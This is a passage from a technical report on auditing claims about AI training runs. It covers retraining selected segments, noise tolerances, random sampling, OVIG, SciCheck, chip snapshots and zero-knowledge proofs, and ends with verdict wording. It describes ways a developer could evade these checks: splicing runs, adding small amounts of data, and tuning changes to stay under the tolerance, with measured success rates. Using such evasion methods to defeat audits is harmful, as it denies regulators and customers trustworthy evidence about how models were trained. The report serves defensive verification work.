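The error is the distance between the retrained and original weights, divided by the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights rather than by the segment's own weight change. An error of 0.955 therefore means that an exact repeat of the recipe ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Saving a checkpoint every 390 steps, once per pass through the data, kept the error below 0.569, which was the error over a whole run with deterministic operations.

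An error of 0.001 on the 2021 scale can be large compared with a single training step. In the GPT-2 estimates, one noisy step has a length of about 1.5, and two independent models lie about 636 apart. Because the scale divides by the distance between independent models, an error of 0.001 would be about 0.64, or more than 40% of the step. The failing segment in the worked example would score only 0.14 on the same scale. A Verifier should therefore divide the error by the segment's own weight change and set the tolerance just above the errors from honest repeats.

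These results are now dated. The deterministic operations available in 2021 slowed training considerably, reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and brought no improvement for the larger ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues suspected that most of the randomness in that model came from operations the software did not control.

### Exact repeats of language-model training

Developers of language models now have their own reasons to want repeated runs to give identical results, such as working out whether a fault lies in the hardware or the software. According to *DASH* (2026), the industry increasingly treats deterministic training, in which every run produces the same bits, as standard practice. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 wrote deterministic versions of their low-level programs for every stage from pretraining to use. They report "minimal performance overhead" but give no figure in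 that passage.

Other work reports higher costs:

- *DASH* puts the loss of throughput from a deterministic mode at up to 37.9%. Its own scheduling method speeds up the deterministic form of one expensive operation, the backward pass of attention, by up to 1.28 times.
- *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication when programmers fix the order of additions.
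- On a single machine, the reproducible programs in *OPEN-1B* used 3.3% of the processors' peak capacity, about a tenth of what an optimized, non-reproducible set achieved. With six machines the gap to standard software narrowed to a factor of about five, partly because the slow network held the standard software back more.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility of large models is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit, and describes a project that made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. The Prover can't commit in advance to the text that a model writes during reinforcement learning. With exactly reproducible software, the Verifier could check this text by loading a checkpoint, having the model generate the answers again and comparing them with the transcript.

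If a run is exactly reproducible, the Verifier can set the tolerance to zero and should detect even a single altered document. But the Prover must have used deterministic software during the original run, because the Verifier can't remove the noise afterwards. The Verifier usually also needs the same type of chip and the same division of work among the chips. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses this last restriction for training in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format. Until such methods are common, most Verifiers will have to measure the noise.

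### How long a segment should be

Shorter segments give hardware noise less time to grow and take less compute to repeat, but they require more checkpoints. A GPT-2 checkpoint stored in 32-bit numbers, including AdamW's two running averages, takes up about 1.5 gigabytes. The run's 19 checkpoints fill about 28 gigabytes, whereas saving a checkpoint after every step would fill about 27 terabytes.

Very short segments also add overhead, because the Verifier has to load and authenticate a checkpoint for each segment regardless of its length. *OVIG* gives figures for a million-step run in which a committee of five repeats 5% of the segments. Training and verification together take 1.14 times the computation of training alone when segments are 2,000 steps long, and 16.5 times when they are a single step.

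Choi and colleagues suggest that a Prover who saved too few checkpoints could repeat the chosen segment on its own machines and save more. For a segment of 1,000 steps, the Prover could save a checkpoint every 100. The Verifier would confirm that this second run ends near the reported checkpoint, apply the usual tests to the ten new segments and select one. The Prover would then repeat that segment with a checkpoint every 10 steps, and the Verifier would retrain only 10 steps itself. This would also help a Verifier who can't afford the Prover's hardware. The Verifier would need to be sure, however, that the Prover hadn't tailored the second run to the tests. Choi and colleagues leave the idea to future work.

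### Which segments to repeat

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, which ranks the segments in each epoch (a full pass through the data) by weight change and retrains those with the largest changes. They reasoned that valid updates tend to be small, and that a forger's mistakes would be easiest to detect where the weights moved most.

The rule is better suited to an image classifier that passes through its data 200 times than to a language model that sees most of its data once. It would select a few segments from the whole GPT-2 run, which took slightly less than one epoch. The learning rate makes the weight changes largest just after the warm-up, so the Verifier would keep retraining those segments unless it first adjusted for the schedule.

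The number of epochs also affects how much data the Prover has to reveal. If the Verifier repeats one 12-step segment in each 390-step epoch, it repeats about 3% of the training. Over 200 epochs, the formula of Jia and colleagues implies that the Verifier would see about 99.8% of the data, because each epoch exposes a different sample. In a run with one epoch, it would see only about 3%.

Later work cited by Choi and colleagues found that checking only the largest weight changes is unreliable against a determined Prover. Nobody has found a provably robust version of this check.

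The 2023 protocol repeats every segment that one of its tests has flagged, and adds segments chosen at random from the whole run. If a share $s$ of the segments is false and the Verifier repeats $k$ random ones, the probability of including at least one false segment is about

$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

| False segments | Random checks | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 95% |
| 5% | 60 | 95% |
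| 1 in 150 | 10 | 7% |
| 1 in 150 | 75 | 50% |

If a fraction $s$ of the segments are false, the Verifier needs to check about $3/s$ segments at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one, however long the run is. Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread cheating, but they are likely to miss a single false segment. To find one, the Verifier depends on the weight changes and the memorization tests to identify which segments to retrain.

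The compute needed for 60 checks depends on the length of the segments. In a run of 143,000 steps, like Pythia's, 60 segments of 1,000 steps make up 42% of the training, while 60 segments of 50 steps make up 2%. If the Prover falsified one stretch of 1,000 steps, the 60 long checks would have a 42% chance of finding it, and the 60 short ones would have about a 34% chance with a twentieth of the compute. The 34% estimate holds only if the Verifier has all the closely spaced checkpoints and every short piece of the false stretch would fail its check.

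Repeating a false segment doesn't always expose it. If it does so 80% of the time, 60 checks on a run with 5% false segments have a 91% chance of exposing at least one, instead of 95%. Honest segments can also fail. At a false-rejection rate of 0.5% per segment, 60 checks on an honest run have about a 26% chance of producing at least one failure. Choi and colleagues recommend repeating a failed segment several more times before drawing a conclusion. For the segment to be judged false, the reported checkpoint should be a clear outlier among the repeats, not just slightly outside the tolerance.

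The formula also requires that the Prover can't predict which segments the Verifier will choose. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the Verifier draws a fixed number of segments and reveals them epoch by epoch, the Prover knows after the last draw that nobody will check the rest of the run. The Verifier can avoid this by waiting to reveal the segments until the Prover has committed to the whole run, or by selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability.

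### Three recent systems

Three systems from 2025 and 2026 adapt retraining in different ways. Two were tried on language models, but only during post-training.

| | Seddik and colleagues, October 2025 | *OVIG*, June 2026 | Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights | Two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier and an image generator | Three networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, none of them a language model |
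| What the Verifier repeats | Single steps, last layers only | Random segments, in tests up to 4,000 steps long | Ten random segments of 50 steps |
| Honest work rejected | No rate given | At most 0.43% of segments with matching calibration; up to 1.1% otherwise | 0–4.4% of runs |
| False work accepted | No rate given | None in the tests | 31–47% of runs with 10% invented training; 2–4% with 30%; none with 50% |
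| Cost | As little as a third of a training step for each step checked | 14.3% more computation than training alone | 1.5 to 2.3 times a full retraining |

#### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik and colleagues have the Verifier check each training step as soon as the Prover has taken it. The Verifier loads the weights from before the step, freezes the early layers and updates only the last ones. For a single step, this saves work without changing the result much, because the gradient of the last layers depends on weights that both parties share. Over several steps, the Prover's early layers change while the Verifier's stay frozen, so their results diverge even if the Prover is honest, and detection got worse in tests of two to four steps as a result.

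In the backdoor tests, the Prover claimed to have used a clean batch but had poisoned part of it. In most of the models, poisoning 10% of the batch visibly increased the distance between the Prover's output layer and the Verifier's. In Llama 3.2 1B, the increase appeared only when half the batch was poisoned, and the Verifier had to include a few more layers to detect smaller amounts. When the Prover secretly took three additional steps, the distance was more than three times as large as after a single poisoned step.

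Seddik and colleagues report ratios between distances but no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the method is. The Verifier needs the weights before and after each checked step, the exact batch, the full recipe and the same hardware as the Prover. With 19 checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart, the Verifier could use the method only if the Prover repeated a segment and saved the weights at every step. The method also fits LoRA poorly, because LoRA leaves the output layer unchanged.

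#### OVIG

*OVIG* covers the case where a customer pays a provider for post-training. After repeating a segment, the Verifier computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once with the weights from its own run and once with the reported weights. It then compares the two gradients entry by entry. The segment fails if the sizes of the differences exceed a calibrated limit at any of several percentiles. The percentiles keep large differences visible even when they affect only a few weights, a deviation that a single distance can hide.

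The limits are three times the values measured in honest repeats on ten types of graphics processor from two manufacturers, to leave a safety margin. With these limits, the Verifier detected every case in which the provider had dropped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, secretly lowered the numerical precision or altered the input. It rejected no honest segments in those tests. The false-rejection rate was highest, at 1.1%, when the limits were calibrated on one dataset and used for verification on another.

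The same work simulates a provider who knows the tolerance for reproduction error and tries to change chosen predictions without exceeding it. When the Verifier measured only the distance between weights, attempts on Qwen3-4B never succeeded with segments of one or five steps, but they succeeded 5% of the time with 10 steps, 31% with 400 and 100% with 2,000. On the image classifier, 60% succeeded even with single steps. No attempt succeeded against the gradient comparison. These percentages may not carry over to other settings, because the researchers chose predictions about which the model was already nearly undecided and built both the attack and the distance check. Still, the trend supports using short segments, and a Verifier with access to the data could add the gradient comparison with little extra effort.

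*OVIG* assumes much more access than many Verifiers will have. The customer writes the training recipe and makes the data, starting model and settings available to a committee, which must have an honest majority. The provider commits to its checkpoints before the random draw and loses a deposit if a segment fails. When a developer reports on its own model, the Prover writes the recipe, so the method would show only that the training followed the recipe. In most experiments, training changed only a small part of the model, such as about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's four billion weights.

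#### SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who check one another's results. It combines random retraining with a statistical test of the gradients that the Prover reports. Random retraining alone performed as well as the full system on two of the three networks and slightly better on the third.

The Verifier sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error among repeats of its own training. For the image classifier, this gave tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84, so the largest errors among the repeats were between 0.005 and 0.084 over 50 steps. About 3% of honest image-classifier runs still failed the retraining check. Hardware noise evidently causes occasional errors far above the usual level, so a Verifier who has made only a few repeats may set the tolerance too low.

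Every run with tampered gradients or false labels failed, because the tampering affected every segment. Runs with invented stretches passed about as often as the sampling formula predicts. With 10% of the training invented and ten checks, the formula predicts a pass rate of 35%, and the measured rate was 31–47%. A Prover who tampered with only one segment would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught, depending on the length of the run.

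In SciCheck, retraining the selected segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. Most of the computation goes into a complete training run that the Verifier does for calibration, which for a large language model would defeat the purpose of retraining only selected segments. A Verifier could probably calibrate on repeats of the Prover's own segments instead, as the 2023 protocol does. The Verifier must also have the training data and receive the weights, optimizer state and batch order for each selected segment. As described, SciCheck doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run that ends in the submitted model. Nguyen and colleagues note that the Verifier can check this by comparing hashes, since the end of each segment should match the start of the next and the end of the last should match the submitted model.

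## Carrying out the audit and stating the verdict

Choi and colleagues combine their 2023 tests into a single protocol, with the steps in this order:

1. Compare the last checkpoint with the model under audit. If they differ, stop until the Prover explains why.
2. Hash the dataset to get the seed, the data order and the validation set, and use these in the later steps.
3. Compute the starting weights from the seed. If the first checkpoint doesn't match them, reject the transcript.
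4. Run the memorization test on 1% of each segment's data. If a segment fails, try a larger sample; if it fails again, retrain it or reject the transcript.
5. Estimate how much of each segment's data the Prover could have left out. If this exceeds the chosen limit, put the segment on the retraining list.
6. Compute the validation loss of every checkpoint. If it jumps, put the segment on the list.
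7. Compare each weight change with those of nearby segments. If it stands out, put the segment on the list.
8. Add some randomly chosen segments to the list.
9. Retrain every segment on the list. If a result lies outside the tolerance, repeat the segment; if the reported checkpoint is still a clear outlier, treat the transcript as false.
10. If nothing has failed, accept the transcript.

Choi and colleagues don't say what an auditor should do after a mismatch at step 1. Stopping the audit there makes sense because none of the later steps can detect training done after the last listed checkpoint.

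Step 3 is the only step where a single mismatch leads straight to rejection, so the Verifier must be sure it has computed the right starting weights. According to *OPEN-1B*, a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different series of random numbers from the same seed. Its developers used a generator that computes each number from the seed and the number's position, which gives the same result on any machine. The Prover and the Verifier should agree on such a generator before training.

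If the developer didn't follow the hash rule, the Verifier can't carry out steps 2 and 3 and has to take the data order from the transcript. A different dataset might then fit the checkpoints equally well, even if every other test passes, and the Verifier should say so in the verdict.

### Computation and storage

The loss calculations take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, and retraining adds a percentage equal to the share of segments on the list. The table applies this to a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens in 150 equal segments. Its figures are estimates, not results from a real audit, and they assume six operations per weight per token and an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, running at 40% of its peak speed. The original training would then take about 2,430 H100-days.

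| Segments retrained once | Share of training, with loss checks | H100-days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 32 |
| 6 | 5.3% | 130 |
| 15 | 11.3% | 276 |
| 60 | 41.3% | 1,005 |

If the Verifier retrained each of six segments four times to measure hardware noise, the total would rise from 5.3% to 17.3%. Computing the weight changes adds almost nothing to it.

Each checkpoint of this model takes up 14 GB if it contains only 16-bit weights, so 150 of them need about 2.1 TB. With 32-bit weights and Adam's two running averages, a checkpoint is 84 GB and the series about 12.6 TB. The training data add about 8 TB if each token takes four bytes. A Prover could save space by keeping the optimizer state for only some checkpoints, but the Verifier could then restart training only from those. The Prover would therefore need to know which segments the Verifier will choose before discarding any optimizer states.

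For a model with 405 billion weights, the same calculation gives about 120 TB for 16-bit weights and 730 TB for full checkpoints. A developer of such a model could probably store this much data without difficulty. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes 81 TB as modest next to the storage that large training clusters already have.

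An audit is impossible if the Prover has deleted the files, so both sides should agree before training on which files to keep and for how long. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that enforcing rules based on training computation relies on developers' own reports. They cite the threshold of about $10^{25}$ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, which was in force when they wrote.

### Access to weights, data and hardware

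The 2023 protocol assumes that the Verifier is allowed to see the Prover's data, weights and code, and will keep them secret. A company may not want to show these to a regulator, and a government is even less likely to show them to a rival.

Shavit proposes that the Prover and the Verifier share a cluster of chips that both trust, disconnected from outside networks. The Prover first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript. It later loads the files themselves onto the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes and runs the tests. The Verifier learns the results but never sees the files. The cluster can also check whether the training complied with the rules, for example by running the final model on agreed benchmarks.

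The Prover has to be sure that the Verifier's programs don't leak information through their results. This is harder if the Verifier keeps some tests secret, as Shavit also suggests. One remedy would be to limit how much information can leave the site. A pass or fail for each of 150 segments is only 150 bits, far too little to reveal the weights.

The site also needs chips comparable to the Prover's to keep hardware noise low. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the Verifier may be unable to get them if they are proprietary or very expensive.

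The OPEN-1B developers removed this requirement for their own model by making every operation give identical results on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, and they invite many independent auditors to check a few steps each. At the speed they report for training on a single machine, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat one step of the main phase and about a day for 100. Auditors still have to trust a proprietary software library from Gensyn, the company that trained the model.

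### Snapshots that the Prover does not choose

In an ordinary audit, the Prover decides which checkpoints to save and submit, and can omit an entire training run. Shavit's 2023 proposal would remove part of this choice by having the chips record what they are training.

While a large model trains, each chip holds part of the weights, called a shard. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause training, copy the shard to the Prover's storage and compute its hash. The chip would keep the hash or send it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The moments must be random, or the Prover could swap in false weights just before each copy. Later, the Prover would have to produce the shard that matches each hash, along with a transcript of the training that produced that shard.

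In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, so a 30-day run on 1,000 chips would leave about 3,000 snapshots. If the Prover spliced two runs together and hid the early part of the second, that part would also have left snapshots, which the submitted transcript would not account for.

Inspectors would have to examine some of the chips in person to read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. If the Prover had 100,000 chips, inspectors would need 771 inspections a year to catch a run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP, and 24,300 to catch one the size of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The method is therefore much better suited to very large runs.

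It also has gaps. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that regulators would have to wait six to ten years if verification required new, specially designed chips. A system that relied mainly on changes to existing chips' software might be ready sooner.

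### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a cryptographic proof, the Verifier would not have to retrain anything or own comparable chips. The Prover commits to its data and weights, then computes a file showing that the declared procedure, applied to those data, produces those weights. Unless the Prover can break the underlying cryptography, it has a negligible chance of making a file that passes the Verifier's check when the claim is false. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the data or weights beyond the truth of the claim.

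A full proof of this kind rules out even one undeclared document in the steps it covers, whereas the statistical tests can miss an addition of 5% to a segment. But the proof doesn't show that the declared data are harmless. It also doesn't show that the starting weights were untrained, unless it covers how the Prover generated them.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to make the proof. *zkDL* (2023) was an early system for networks of about 10 million weights, and Liu and Sharma report that it takes less than a second per training step. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs far more computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, a 2026 system that handles much larger models but only LoRA fine-tuning.

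| System | What it proves | Largest model in these reports | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Training steps | About 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step |
| Kaizen | Training steps | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

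At Kaizen's speed, proving 18,000 training steps, the number in the GPT-2 run, would take about half a year for a network less than a tenth of GPT-2's size. Proving fine-tuning is closer to practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step of training a small adapter takes 16.8 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take about two days. Combining the 10,000 proofs into a single certificate took under nine minutes on four graphics processors.

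The last row of the table, zkLLMPoT, is a different kind of proof. The Prover commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test text, then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The score, which might measure how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests, could support a claim about the result of safety training, but it is not evidence of how the model was trained. The times are sums of separate benchmarks on artificial inputs, not measurements of complete proofs for real models.

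Existing proofs of training also replace the chips' floating-point arithmetic with exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so they check a slightly different calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for pretraining that would check the calculation the chips actually performed. The Prover would publish hashes of intermediate results at every step, while a separate device recorded the traffic between machines. The Verifier would then demand proofs for randomly chosen parts of the calculation.

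They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Nobody has built it yet, and they estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, and thirteen technical problems remain open. They write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, for a model with a million weights or more. That claim conflicts with the figures for zkDL and Kaizen, unless it refers to a proof of the chips' actual floating-point arithmetic.

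The proposed design also relies on sampling. Checking 4,605 random entries of a result would almost certainly detect a change to 1% of them. If only 0.01% were changed, the check would miss the change about 63% of the time, so the Verifier would depend on repeated challenges.

Secure hardware can instead sign a record of what it has run, with much less overhead. *OVIG* points out that such a record is only as reliable as the chip's isolation from the rest of the machine, and that recent research has found weaknesses in AI workloads of this kind.

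### What a pass or a fail supports

The same audit can provide strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another, so the Verifier should report on each claim separately. The table applies to audits in which the Prover followed the hash rule and the Verifier completed all ten steps.

| Claim | If the checks pass | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous run | Strong evidence against a splice between separate runs; weak evidence against one between recent branches | Strong evidence against the claim if retraining fails too; a flag alone may come from a mislabelled file |
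| No forbidden data | Evidence against large additions, especially in retrained segments; very little against small ones | Retraining can show that the transcript is wrong, but not that the extra data were forbidden |
| Computation below a limit | Evidence about the declared run, but not about other runs or abandoned branches | Suggests undeclared steps, but gives only a rough idea of how many |
| Untrained start | Strong evidence if the starting weights match the seed and the early segments pass retraining | The Prover broke the hash rule or used a different random number generator; the weights may still be untrained |
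| Required safety training done | Evidence that the model trained on most of the declared examples, but not that it behaves safely | Reason to suspect missing training, which retraining can confirm |
| No backdoor | Almost no evidence | Reason to search the data and the model, but not evidence of a backdoor |

The Verifier shouldn't accept the claim that training started from untrained weights just because the first checkpoint matches the seed. Any Prover can compute the correct starting weights and then continue the list with checkpoints from a model it trained earlier. The match supports the claim only if the declared training leads from those weights to the next checkpoints.

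Choi and colleagues want a transcript reliable enough for someone to search its code and data for backdoors, which is a more modest aim than detecting them. Someone still has to do that search, and a few harmful examples may be hard to find among trillions of tokens.

The row on safety training applies best to supervised fine-tuning, because the hash rule doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

### Wording the verdict

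The verdict should state what the Verifier checked, what it found and what it could have missed. Three categories are enough: consistent, unexplained and contradicted. The examples below use invented figures.

A transcript is consistent if it has passed every step, including retraining of any flagged segments:

> The checkpoints are *consistent* with the declared training. The first matches the seed, and the last matches the model under audit. The Verifier retrained 12 of 150 segments, and all 12 results were within the tolerance. These checks could have missed small additions of data, and they provide no evidence about other training runs.

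The Verifier should avoid the word "verified" here, because readers may take it to mean that the Prover has proved every claim.

A result is unexplained if a test has failed and the Verifier can't yet tell why:

> *Unexplained.* The weights changed 24% more in segment 41 than in the segments around it, and the training log contains no explanation. The Verifier could not retrain the segment because the Prover did not supply the optimizer state. The Verifier has reached no conclusion about this segment and asks the Prover to supply that file within 30 days.

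Awkward cases shouldn't stay "unexplained" permanently. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. That is reasonable if the Prover agreed in advance to keep the file, but much less so if nobody asked for it until after training.

The Verifier should call a claim contradicted only if the evidence remains after repeated retraining, or if a comparison that should be exact has failed and the Verifier has ruled out a technical cause:

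> *Contradicted.* The declared data and settings do not produce the reported checkpoint at the end of segment 41. Four repeats of the segment differed from one another by at most 0.04 of the segment's weight change, while the reported checkpoint differed from them by 0.64. The transcript is therefore wrong about this segment. The tests do not show what the Prover did instead, or whether the error was deliberate.

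Honest records can contain errors, as OLMo 2's configuration file did, so the Verifier should ask for a corrected transcript and retrain the segment from it before accusing a Prover of lying. If the corrected transcript reproduces the checkpoint, the Verifier still has to decide whether the newly disclosed training broke a rule.
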